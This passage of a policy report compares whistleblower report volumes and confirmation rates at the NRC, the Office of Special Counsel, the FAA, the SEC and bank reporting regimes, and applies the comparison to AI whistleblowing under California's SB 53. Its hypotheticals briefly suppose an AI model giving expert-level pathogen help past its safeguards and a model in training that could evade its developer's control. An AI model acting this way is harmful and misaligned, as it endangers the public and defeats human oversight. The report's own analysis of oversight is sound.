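| Year received | Allegations about operating reactors | At least one concern substantiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 169 | 30 | 18% |
| 2023 | 194 | 50 | 26% |
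| 2024 | 167 | 23 | 14% |
| 2025 | 138 | 24 | 17% |

An allegation counts as substantiated here if the NRC confirmed at least one of its concerns. The shares for recent years may still rise, because in June 2026 the NRC was still evaluating 81 allegations about operating reactors, including some received that year, according to its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

Substantiated allegations also cluster at particular plants. In 2023 the agency substantiated eight of the ten allegations about the River Bend plant in Louisiana and none of the six about Hatch in Georgia. Several workers may report the same fault, so fifty substantiated allegations may involve fewer than fifty separate problems.

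### How many lead to regulatory action

The NRC also counts the substantiated allegations that led it to act against a plant, for example by citing a violation or issuing an order, but its published counts conflict. The November 2024 edition of *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists about 30 such allegations since 2020, out of roughly 140 substantiated allegations in *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* for the same period. The June 2026 edition lists only three since 2022.

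The different periods do not explain this. The older table lists five allegations about the South Texas plant that led to action, apparently from 2022 and 2023, and the newer table lists none. The agency may have changed what it counts, but neither table mentions a change. Another copy of the June 2026 table contains more than 120 entries, which closely match the list of all substantiated allegations, so that copy probably has the wrong heading.

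The NRC acted against the plant in 2% to 20% of substantiated cases, depending on which edition is right. That would be at most about one in 25 of all reactor allegations. The other substantiated reports were not necessarily trivial, because a worker can be right about a problem that breaks no rule or that plant managers fix as soon as they hear of it.

None of these tables has a category for reports made in bad faith.

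### When a surge in reports is a warning

The NRC treats a sudden rise in allegations as a possible sign that workers no longer trust their managers with safety problems, so it looks for plants with unusually high numbers. In 2024 the median reactor site produced three allegations from people who worked there or wrote anonymously. The NRC looks more closely at a two-reactor site if it produces more than three times the median. Two sites did so that year. Saint Lucie in Florida went from 4 allegations to 20, and Quad Cities in Illinois from 3 to 11.

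At Quad Cities, inspectors interviewed 179 people and concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns. One anonymous report had claimed otherwise, but it was too vague for the agency to evaluate.

At Saint Lucie, an inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although most were hesitant to use the plant's employee concerns programme. A second group, led by another assessor, interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. It concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors, and the NRC substantiated the allegation.

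If the agency had relied on the first 12 interviews, it might have closed a true report as unsubstantiated. The people interviewed could all have told the truth, because the problem was in a different department.

The two plants also show that the number of reports alone is weak evidence of how safe a plant is. Reports surged at both, but inspectors found a serious problem at only one.

### Federal employees and the "substantial likelihood" test

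Federal employees can also report wrongdoing in their agencies to the Office of Special Counsel. They may report breaches of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, censorship of research, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The office received 2,535 disclosures in fiscal year 2025, the most in its history.

The law gives the office 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals wrongdoing of one of these kinds. If it finds that there is, it refers the disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. The office's lawyers then review whether the agency's report is adequate and reasonable. The Special Counsel sends the report to the President and Congress, with any comments from the whistleblower.

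This test determines whether the government must investigate, while the belief standard determines whether the employee is protected. Suppose a nurse at a veterans' hospital sees two odd invoices and concludes that the hospital is buying counterfeit drugs. Her belief may be reasonable enough to protect her job even if two invoices are too little evidence for a referral.

The table gives the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's figures, with percentages calculated from them.

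| Fiscal year | Disclosures received | Referred to agency heads | Agency reports sent to President and Congress | Reports substantiating wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 (61%) |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 (63%) |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 (79%) |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 (61%) |

The 30 substantiated cases in 2025 equal about 1% of that year's 2,535 disclosures, but this is not the share of disclosures that were true, because the two figures cover different groups of cases. The office sent 49 reports that year and made only 23 new referrals, so at least 26 of the reports must have come from earlier referrals, assuming it counts both in the same way. Some of the 2025 disclosures will not produce a report until 2026 or later. Calculating a proper rate would require following one year's disclosures until the office had closed them all, which its annual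 report does not do.

POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's finding that the office referred only 27 of the 2,535 disclosures. The official figure is 23. The same table lists 27 for 2022, so the firm may have read the wrong column or used a provisional count. The correction lowers the share from 1.1% to 0.9%, which slightly strengthens POGO's complaint.

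The office referred between 19 and 28 disclosures each year while the number it received almost tripled. This could be because the additional disclosures were mostly weak, or because the office aimed for a fairly fixed number of referrals. According to POGO, its target was 60 in 2024 and is 20 for 2026, which makes the second explanation plausible. If the office has become more selective, agencies should substantiate a larger share of the cases it refers. That share has not risen steadily, though many of the reports so far concern older referrals.

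The office may close a disclosure without referral because it is too vague, falls outside the six categories or duplicates another report. The office can also pass a disclosure informally to an agency's inspector general. The inspector general might then confirm it without it being counted among the substantiated cases in the table.

When the office refers a disclosure, the accused agency itself investigates. Agencies still substantiated wrongdoing in about three-fifths of the 2025 reports. In one case, mine inspectors disclosed that their agency had falsely listed active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which allowed it to skip mandatory inspections. In another, employees of an agricultural research centre in Maryland reported broken elevators and fire suppression systems, and buildings without running water. An investigator can check claims like these by visiting the site.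 The office's figures, like the NRC's, contain no count of bad-faith disclosures.

### Boeing before and after the door plug

There are figures on how many whistleblower reports aviation regulators receive, but almost none on how accurate those reports are. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. From that day until the end of May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That was about 28 times the 2023 rate.

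Boeing employees also raised more concerns internally. Use of Speak Up, the company's internal reporting tool, increased 500% in early 2024, according to Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents*.

Most of the increase must reflect a change in what employees noticed or were willing to report, because Boeing's factories are very unlikely to have suddenly become 28 times more dangerous. Some employees had probably known about problems for months and now thought that somebody would listen, which would add true reports that previously went unmade. Others may have looked again at minor defects and found them alarming, which would add more false alarms. The totals do not show how much of the increase came from each group.

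Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, called the surge "encouraging" in AirlineGeeks' *‘Not a One-Year Project:’ FAA Vows to Continue Boeing Scrutiny* (2025). By August 2024, the agency had also doubled the number of enforcement cases it opened against Boeing, according to Koenig's Associated Press report, *FAA has doubled the cases it has opened against Boeing* (2024).

Those cases cannot all be credited to the whistleblowers, because the FAA had also put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and carried out an unusual number of audits, either of which could have uncovered the same problems. The FAA's most drastic measures came too early to be a response to most of the reports. According to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident and later that month stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production.

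At least one inquiry did begin after employee whistleblowers alleged that Boeing took shortcuts in assembling two other aircraft, the 787 and 777. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened it in March 2024, according to its report *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). But opening an inquiry does not confirm the allegations. The FAA does not appear to have published how many of the 126 reports it confirmed, or whether it thought any were dishonest.

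### What can be compared

| | NRC, reactor concerns | Special Counsel disclosures | FAA reports about Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | NRC staff, often with information from the plant | The agency accused | FAA |
| Which reports the rate covers | Concerns that the NRC accepts as allegations | Cases that reached the final report stage | No rate published |
| Share substantiated | About 22%, 2020–2024 | 61%, fiscal year 2025 | Unknown |
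| Count of bad-faith reports | None | None | None found |

The Special Counsel's 61% covers only cases that had already passed the likelihood test, while the NRC applies no such test before counting an allegation. The NRC's rate would almost certainly be higher if it counted only allegations that its review boards considered likely to be true. The difference between the two rates therefore does not necessarily mean that federal employees are three times as reliable as nuclear workers.

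Dividing substantiated cases by all the reports the agencies receive reverses the ranking. Over the four years in the table, the Special Counsel received 6,457 disclosures and sent 153 reports that substantiated wrongdoing, a ratio of about 2%, far below the NRC's 22%. But most of the 6,457 disclosures never led to a formal investigation, and the ratio still mixes cases from different years. It reflects how the office selects cases more than how often federal employees are right.

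A rate of confirmed reports is more useful as a minimum. If investigators never confirm a false report, then:

share confirmed = share true × chance that investigators confirm a true report

If the NRC recognizes every true concern about a reactor, 22% of concerns are true. If it recognizes only half of the true ones, 44% are true, and if it recognizes a third, about 66% are. We cannot tell from the confirmed share which of these figures is right. The NRC could find out by giving a random sample of closed cases to a second team with more time and seeing how many that team confirmed.

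The NRC's 22% is close to the share of true reports in the earlier invented example, about 20%, but it measures how many reports were confirmed rather than how many were true. The true share at the NRC is probably higher than 22%, because investigators seem more likely to miss a real problem than to confirm an imaginary one.

### How a true warning goes unconfirmed

Saint Lucie was nearly one such case, because the first inspectors spoke to the wrong departments. The vague complaint at Quad Cities could be another. It was anonymous, so the NRC may have had no way to ask for a date, a name or an example. The agency closed the complaint without finding out whether it was true.

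Other true reports go unconfirmed because the evidence changes before an inspector sees it. Suppose a technician reports a leaking pump on Monday, the plant replaces it on Tuesday, and an inspector finds a dry floor on Thursday. She can still confirm the report if the plant recorded the repair. Otherwise, she may have to choose between the technician's word and the supervisor's. If she can't confirm the report, it lowers the confirmation rate even though it may have prevented an accident.

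An investigator may also confirm the facts in a report but reject its conclusion. For example, a worker may report that a pipe is cracked and will burst within a year, and the investigator may find the crack but disagree that the pipe will burst that soon. The NRC could count this allegation as substantiated because one of the concerns in it is true, while an agency that asked only whether the pipe was about to burst would record a false alarm.

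### Why future dangers are harder to confirm

Officials can check a report of a broken rule by comparing what happened with what the rule requires. If Joan reports that her company took 20 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident instead of the permitted 15, an official can check her claim with two dates. Similarly, investigators could identify mines falsely listed as abandoned by comparing the official list with mines that were still operating.

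Joan's warning about the pathogen has several parts, each harder to confirm than the last. An official could read her logs to see what the model told her. A biologist could judge whether that was expert-level help, though another might disagree. Whether the help would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths depends on what some unknown person might do with it and whether they could have managed without it. Inspectors can't verify that the way they could verify that a fire sprinkler works.

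Waiting to see whether the harm occurs would be a poor test of a warning, even if regulators were willing to wait. Suppose 100 engineers each correctly warn that a different model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. On average, five of the models will cause one. A regulator who counted only the warnings followed by disasters as confirmed would classify about 95 accurate warnings as false alarms.

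Nuclear regulators avoid much of this difficulty by setting specific safety rules. If a rule requires a plant to test its backup pumps every month, an inspector can substantiate a report of a missed test without showing that the reactor would have melted down. AI has fewer such rules, but a developer's published safety documents could partly fill the gap. If Joan's company had promised not to release any model that gives expert-level help with pathogens, an official could compare her test results with that promise instead of predicting how many people might die.

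The company's actual plan allows the release, so the official would find no broken promise. She could conclude that Joan's test was sound and the danger credible, but that nobody had broken a rule. If her form offered only "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated", neither would fit that conclusion well.

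## When reports exceed the capacity to check them

An official can weigh Joan's test results only by reading her letter before the model's release in May. Whether that happens depends on how many other letters have arrived and how many people are reading them. The main American example of an agency that receives many reports is the SEC, which takes tips about breaches of securities law from anyone, including investors and competitors, and pays for those that lead to large penalties.

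### Two people who sent 33,000 tips

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two people sent over 14,000 the year before, or roughly 28 each per working day. The table subtracts their tips and draws on that report, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and an SEC letter to Senator Grassley (2024).

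| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | Unknown | At most 12,210 |
| 2022 | 12,322 | Unknown | At most 12,322 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Total tips doubled between 2022 and 2024. The two people account for the whole increase unless they had already sent more than about 1,300 tips in 2022. In 2025 the total grew by only 8%, but tips from everyone else grew by more than a third. The totals therefore suggest a sharp rise that then slowed, while tips from everyone else followed nearly the opposite pattern. The SEC's report does not explain the 2025 rise.

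Observers misread the earlier surge. JD Supra took the 2023 jump as a sign that people knew about the programme and were comfortable using it. The SEC's June 2024 letter to Grassley praised an "unprecedented level of public participation" without mentioning that two people had sent more than a third of the tips. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, separated out those two people's tips once the SEC had disclosed the figures, and concluded that the programme was levelling off. That was a fair reading of the 2024 data, but the following year's data contradicted it.

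Heavy filers can also distort breakdowns of tips by state and type of allegation. The SEC's 2024 report lists South Carolina as the state that produced the most tips, ahead of Florida and California, which have several times its population. One of the two heaviest filers may well live there. The share of tips alleging market manipulation rose from 24% to 37% that year, and the SEC notes that the 2024 breakdown includes the pair's tips. An analyst looking for new kinds of fraud could have mistaken the pair's interests for a national trend.

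Carlton Fields calls the usefulness of these tips "questionable", which seems right, since few people could find 28 violations a day. But the SEC does not accuse the two of lying. Someone running software that flags odd trades could send thousands of tips in good faith.

### How the SEC sorts its tips

The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's enforcement division, examines every tip to find those that deserve more work. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), it sends promising tips to one of 11 regional offices, a specialist unit or a team at headquarters. Tips about an existing investigation go to the staff already working on it. Tips that name the people involved, give examples of fraudulent transactions or point to non-public documents are more likely to reach an investigator.

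In April 2024 the office had 24 attorneys, two of them on loan, three accountants, three market surveillance specialists and two analysts. In fiscal year 2023 it had processed over 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals, including some from outside the whistleblower programme. If each of those 32 people spent 1,600 hours a year on this work, they would have about an hour and a quarter per report. The true average is probably lower, because they have other duties and can presumably close repeated, near-identical tips from one sender in seconds.

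The recent fall in SEC whistleblower awards is weak evidence that tips overwhelmed the staff who process them. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) reported that only 68 people received awards in 2023, down from more than 100 in each of the two previous years. The SEC's final orders on award claims, including refusals, fell from 315 in 2021 to 163 in 2024. But the Office of the Whistleblower, which handles award claims, does not process tips. Showing that tips overwhelmed staff would require data on how long good tips wait for triage, which the annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not give.

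### What a bar stops

The SEC can permanently bar people who abuse the programme. Under the rule reproduced in eCFR's *Eligibility and forms*, it may bar someone who makes three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case for which they want a reward, or someone who the SEC or a court has found knowingly made materially false statements. Before a bar, the Office of the Whistleblower must warn the applicant about the first three frivolous applications and give them 30 days to withdraw those applications.

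The SEC barred one person in 2024 and five in 2025. In one of the five cases, described in the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2024), the claimant said they had lost $20 trillion and listed web pages without explaining them. Four of their seven award applications identified no tip. Another claimant had sent tips about coordinated trading and sought rewards in three unrelated cases. He replied that he had not known he needed to name specific companies, according to the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025). The SEC barred him for making unconnected claims and did not find that he had lied.

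The bar appears to stop award claims but not tips. Under the rule, the Office of the Whistleblower will not accept or act on any other "applications" from a barred person, and both orders extend the bar to pending applications and "all future award claims". The SEC sometimes describes the bar more loosely. Its FAQ refers at one point to three frivolous "tips", and its *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) mention people barred from "otherwise participating in the program". But none of these texts requires the Office of Market Intelligence to discard a barred person's tips.

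An older case may have caused some of the confusion. In 2014, six years before the present rule, the SEC acted against a person who had filed 196 award applications, all but one of which lacked even a superficial connection to the cases. *SEC Bans Repeat Bad Faith Tipster from Future Submissions* (2014), by the law firm Proskauer, described the order as prohibiting any future submissions. The SEC also made a rare official finding of bad faith, determining that the person had knowingly made false statements over several years. The person's claims delayed awards to three legitimate whistleblowers.

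The SEC considers a bar only when somebody applies for an award, so someone who sends 7,000 tips a year and never asks for money cannot be barred. The SEC has not said whether it has barred either of the two heavy filers. Even if it barred both, they could probably keep sending tips.

A person who has been wrong a hundred times may be right the next time, which is a good reason to keep accepting their reports. The SEC's rules also protect employees from retaliation whether or not they qualify for an award, so an employee barred from awards would probably keep that protection.

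### What rewards add to the volume

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties. Its largest award, in May 2023, was $279 million. Awards that large could lead people to report guesses as well as evidence.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, said it was "no coincidence" that tips rose as awards did (Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Had a Record Setting 2023 Fiscal Year*). Later figures fit his claim poorly. Awards fell from nearly $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and about $60 million in 2025, while tips from everyone but the two heavy filers stayed flat and then rose. This suggests that other causes matter too, but it does not refute Kohn, because news of a huge award may take a year or two to bring in tips.

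Rewards also add work, because staff must review claims for the money as well as tips. Each time the SEC wins a large enough case, it posts a notice, and anyone may claim a share within 90 days. The Office of the Whistleblower received 396 such applications in 2024 and had 18 attorneys, who also worked on retaliation issues and answered calls from the public. In 2021 the SEC barred a claimant who had filed hundreds of applications, often withdrawing and resubmitting them (SEC).

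Because SB 53 pays no rewards, California will have no second queue for reward claims. That removes one source of frivolous reports, but it wouldn't deter people like the two heavy filers if they weren't motivated by money. SB 53 protects only covered employees, but anyone can write to the Attorney General. His office also runs a general whistleblower hotline and, LawAI notes, must refer calls to the appropriate authority.

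### Banks that cry wolf

The best-known theory of excess reporting concerns banks. American banks must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money, and they face fines if they miss a case. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), named after the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught villagers to ignore him.

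In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and forms an imperfect judgement of how suspicious each one is. It decides which to report, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The government cannot see the bank's judgement, and it can fine the bank only when it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report.

A simplified example shows why large fines backfire. Suppose a report costs the bank $100 to prepare and the fine for a missed case is $10,000. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1% chance of leading to a fine. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the bank reports thousands of transactions that it thinks are almost certainly innocent. With a high enough fine, it reports everything. The government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing, because it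 can't use the reports to tell suspicious customers from ordinary ones.

So more reports can carry less information, even though every report is honest. Takáts argued that the model fitted what happened in the United States, where reports rose steeply after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 while prosecutions for money laundering fell. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks think before filing.

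The number of reports has kept growing. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4% of their reports.

This 4% is a poor measure of how useful the reports are, and it comes from banks that would like to file fewer of them. Investigators can search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank, and an old report may become useful when the customer's name comes up years later. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service says that the main suspect appears in a bank filing in more than four-fifths of the cases it recommends for prosecution. But that figure overstates the reports' usefulness, because it includes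 routine reports of large cash payments and does not show that a filing started the case.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Takáts's mechanism requires a penalty for silence, and SB 53 does not punish employees who say nothing. Joan would have been safer from her employer if she had never written to the Attorney General. A bank can use software to file thousands of reports at little risk to itself, but an engineer who reports risks her reputation and her career. Legal protection makes reporting safer, but only a duty to report, which penalizes silence, pushes people to report things they do not believe.

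The weak performer who expects to lose his job is an exception. He does lose something by staying silent, because a report might make his employer hesitate to dismiss him. The theory therefore fits him better than it fits his colleagues, although he is deciding whether to file a single report, while a bank has millions of transactions to consider.

It applies best to the developers. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. A cautious legal department might report every odd event in case one later counts as a critical safety incident. If California receives a large number of defensive reports about AI, they are more likely to come from companies than from whistleblowers.

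### How many experts California would need

Nobody has published the number of covered employees. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed SB 53's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and others may have done so since. The estimate below therefore uses invented figures, chosen to span a wide range.

Older industries give a rough idea of how often people report. If America's operating reactors employ about 60,000 people, the NRC's recent totals come to around three allegations a year per 1,000 workers. AI employees might report more often because they disagree more about what is dangerous. Two of the scenarios therefore assume much higher rates.

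The last scenario is deliberately extreme. In it, each of the 1,386 people who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 sends California a report, whether or not SB 53 would protect them for doing so.

The estimate assumes that an expert spends four hours sorting each report, about three times the SEC's average, because sorting may require reading test logs. It also assumes that one report in five needs a full investigation taking 200 hours, and that each expert spends 1,600 hours a year on reports.

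| Invented scenario | People who could report | Reports a year | Experts for triage | Experts for investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of "covered employee", nuclear reporting rate | 500 | 1 or 2 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Broad reading, 2 reports per 100 people | 5,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| A wider law covering all staff, 5 reports per 100 people | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 25 |
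| Every signatory files once | 1,386 | 1,386 | 3.5 | 35 |

Under the narrow reading, one part-time official could handle every report, so the worry about overload would be groundless. The broad reading would require only about three experts, and the extreme case about 38. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, those 38 would cost about $11 million a year, which would be worth spending if they gave the state slightly more than a 1% chance each year of preventing a billion-dollar disaster.

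The results depend most on how long investigations take. If each one took 1,000 hours, because officials had to rerun a developer's tests and interview its staff, investigating the signatories' reports would take more than 170 people. California might struggle to hire even ten, since people who can judge whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen can earn far more at the companies they would investigate. LawAI says both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need access to such expertise.

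An annual average also understates the workload in the worst weeks. A 28-fold surge like the one at Boeing would turn 100 AI reports a year into more than 200 a month. If all 1,386 signatories wrote in the same week, three experts reading the letters in order, at four hours each, would need about 14 months. An urgent warning near the end could go unread for a year. If the experts first spent ten minutes on each letter to find the urgent ones, that first pass would take under three weeks.

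Many of those letters would also be much alike. If a thousand people wrote that the industry is moving too fast, an official could treat their letters as one file. Most such letters would probably fall short of SB 53's "specific and substantial danger" standard anyway. Fifty detailed reports about 50 different models would be harder to handle because no one could group them.

### What is known about AI reports so far

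Neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under SB 53. Their annual summaries to the Legislature and the Governor begin on 1 January 2027.

The Attorney General's summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that his office has reviewed since the previous summary. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for reports of critical safety incidents, which both developers and members of the public may submit. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

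The Attorney General could meet these requirements with a summary that contains very little information. SB 53 does not require him to state how many reports his office confirmed, how long they waited or whether any were dishonest. Unread reports need not appear either, because the summary covers those his office has reviewed. A low number in 2027 could mean that employees sent few reports or that officials had time to read only some of them. The Attorney General could make clear which by also publishing the number of reports received.

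The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a model's provider can anonymously submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions. The office does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool.

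## What the law can require an employee to believe

The number of letters that reach the Attorney General depends partly on how sure an employee must be before the law protects her for sending one. Suppose Joan had run her pathogen test only once, the model had given what looked like expert-level help, and no biologist had read the answers. American legislatures and courts have used at least four belief standards, and whether the law would protect her letter depends on which one applied.

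| Standard | What Joan must show | Where it applies | Is one test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | She honestly believed in the danger | Illinois' general law | Yes, if she was sincere |
| Reasonable belief | She believed it, and someone with her training could have too | Sarbanes-Oxley, and probably SB 53 | Probably |
| Disinterested observer | An outsider could agree, given the facts she knew or could easily find out | Federal employees | Only if a second test would have been hard to run |
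| Actual violation | The company really broke a law | New York until 2022 | No, unless the release was illegal |

### From an honest belief to a proven violation

The core section of Illinois's general whistleblower law, *740 ILCS 174/15*, protects an employee with "a good faith belief" that the employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger. Until 2025 the state required "reasonable cause". The National Law Review wrote that the new wording might make claims easier to bring, but that Illinois courts had not yet defined it.

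Minnesota has a clearer precedent. In 2013 its legislature defined good faith to exclude only statements that the employee knows to be false or makes in reckless disregard of the truth. The state's supreme court held in *Friedlander v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2017) that, after this change, employees no longer had to show that their purpose in reporting was to expose illegal conduct. Under a rule like Minnesota's, Joan would lose if the company found a message in which she told a friend that her test was meaningless. She might also lose if her grounds were so weak that a jury doubted her sincerity.

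Under a reasonable belief standard, the employee's belief must also be one that someone with the same training and experience could have held in the same circumstances. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board read Sarbanes-Oxley this way in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). This standard can be harder for experts to meet. A junior tester might reasonably mistake a model's fluent answer about a pathogen for a working method, but a virologist should notice if one of the steps would kill the culture.

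SB 53's "reasonable cause to believe" standard probably works in much the same way, and LawAI describes it as generally friendly to whistleblowers. SB 1047, California's earlier AI safety bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used "reasonable belief". According to Broad-Cavanagh's *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, that standard would have protected an employee who had good reason to suspect a violation, even if no violation had occurred.

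The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has shaped most of the law on federal whistleblowers, set a slightly different test for federal employees in *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, who worked in education services for the Air Force, had criticised a programme that set standards for colleges teaching on its bases. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, thought his belief was reasonable because he knew the programme and colleagues in similar positions agreed with him. Government Executive's *Legal Briefs* (1999) explains that the court found this too subjective, since a whole office can share a mistake.

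The court asked whether a "disinterested observer" could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. This observer is assumed to know the essential facts that the employee knew and those "readily ascertainable" by the employee, a phrase quoted in the Justice Department's *White v. Lachance* brief. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 2012. The employee still does not have to prove actual wrongdoing, as the judges in *Elkassir v. General Services Administration* repeated.

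The words "readily ascertainable" matter most to someone like Joan. If she could have repeated her test in an afternoon, a court might assume the observer knew what a second run would have shown. If checking the answers would have taken a biologist six weeks, her one result might be enough.

The strictest standard protects only employees who turn out to be right. New York's general whistleblower law used to require an actual violation, and in *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996) an employee of a nuclear laboratory lost because he could show only that he reasonably believed there had been one. The state switched to a reasonable-belief standard in January 2022. In California, an employee who refuses to take part in an activity, instead of reporting it, must still show that the activity would have broken the law (*Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles*, 2019). The strict standard resembles the fact-based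 protection in the Hamburg game, except that a real employee must predict how a court will read the statute.

### When a danger is "substantial and specific"

A statute's belief standard sets how well founded an employee's belief must be, but the statute also specifies what the belief must be about. SB 53, the federal AI bill and the general laws of New York and Illinois all refer to a "substantial and specific" or "specific and substantial" danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, uses the same phrase, and that three decades of case law have interpreted it.

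The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the United States Park Police in 2002. The following year, the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force, and she gave an interview to the Washington Post. Among other things, she disclosed that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway while it was short of officers, according to The Employment Law Group's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. The Interior Department removed her in July 2004.

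The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that her interview was not a protected disclosure. In 2008 the court held that the board had used the wrong standard and sent the case back (Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*). It told the board to consider three factors:

- how likely the danger is to cause harm, since a danger that could do so only in speculative or improbable conditions gets no protection;
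- when the harm may occur, since a harm expected soon has a stronger claim than one in the distant future;
- how bad the harm would be.

The court judged how specific a danger is by the likelihood and timing of the harm, and how substantial it is by the harm's severity.

Officials still found the test hard to apply. In January 2009 the members of the Merit Systems Protection Board could not agree on whether Chambers's statements were protected, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief's Removal*. The court then decided for itself that her statement about the parkway was protected. It threw out one of the misconduct charges against her and upheld three (Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010)). In January 2011, after she had waited more than six years to get her job back, the board ordered the department to cancel her removal because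 the department had not proved the same-action defence. Her lawyers estimated her back pay and legal fees at about $2 million, the Washington Post reported.

California judges do not have to follow *Chambers*, but they may well borrow from it because the wording is so similar. Joan's letter would do well on all three factors if her test was sound. She got past the safeguards in an afternoon, the company planned to release the model in May, and a pathogen could kill many people. A colleague might instead warn that a system still in training will be able to evade its developer's control in two years. The possible harm is greater than in Joan's case, but it is less likely and further off.

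A strict reading of *Chambers* would leave that colleague unprotected however severe the harm, because the statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. This requirement suits AI less well than it suits a parkway, where officials can add patrols once accidents start to rise. An employee may have to report an AI danger long before it becomes imminent if anyone is to prevent it.

### Disagreement over policy

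Federal employees often think their agencies are making bad decisions, and judges do not want to hear a whistleblower case about every one of them. For this reason, the Federal Circuit held in 2004 that an employee who calls a lawful policy gross mismanagement must point to errors so serious that reasonable people could not debate them. White lost because the standards for colleges at issue in the case were debatable.

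According to the Federal Circuit's opinion, the board had applied the same rule to Chambers, calling her interview a "policy disagreement over which reasonable minds might differ". Her warning did concern policy, since the number of officers on a road depends on the budget. But the court held that the rule applies to claims of gross mismanagement, not to claims of danger. An understaffed road can be dangerous even if reasonable people disagree about how much to spend on police.

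In 2012 Congress confirmed that a communication about a lawful policy decision is a protected disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. An employee therefore has no protection for saying "this policy is unwise" but may have it for saying "this policy will probably cause a crash here this winter."

SB 53 has no rule about policy disagreements, and the federal rule does not apply to private companies. But AI employees often argue about choices that informed people disagree on, such as how long to test a model or whether to adopt a design that is harder to monitor. Under the logic of *Chambers*, an employee's warning about such a choice should not lose protection just because her managers can defend the choice.

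The federal AI bill could bring back the debatability test because it covers a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and warn that an employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as proof that the employee lacks protection.

The objection that an employee might have to prove both the danger and the poor response probably overstates the burden. The bill protects information about conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would need good grounds for believing both points, but not proof of either.

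### An American test that came and went

If looser wording encourages bad claims, relaxing a standard should increase the number of claims and lower their success rate. American labour tribunals changed their reading of Sarbanes-Oxley in 2011, which allows a rough check of this prediction.

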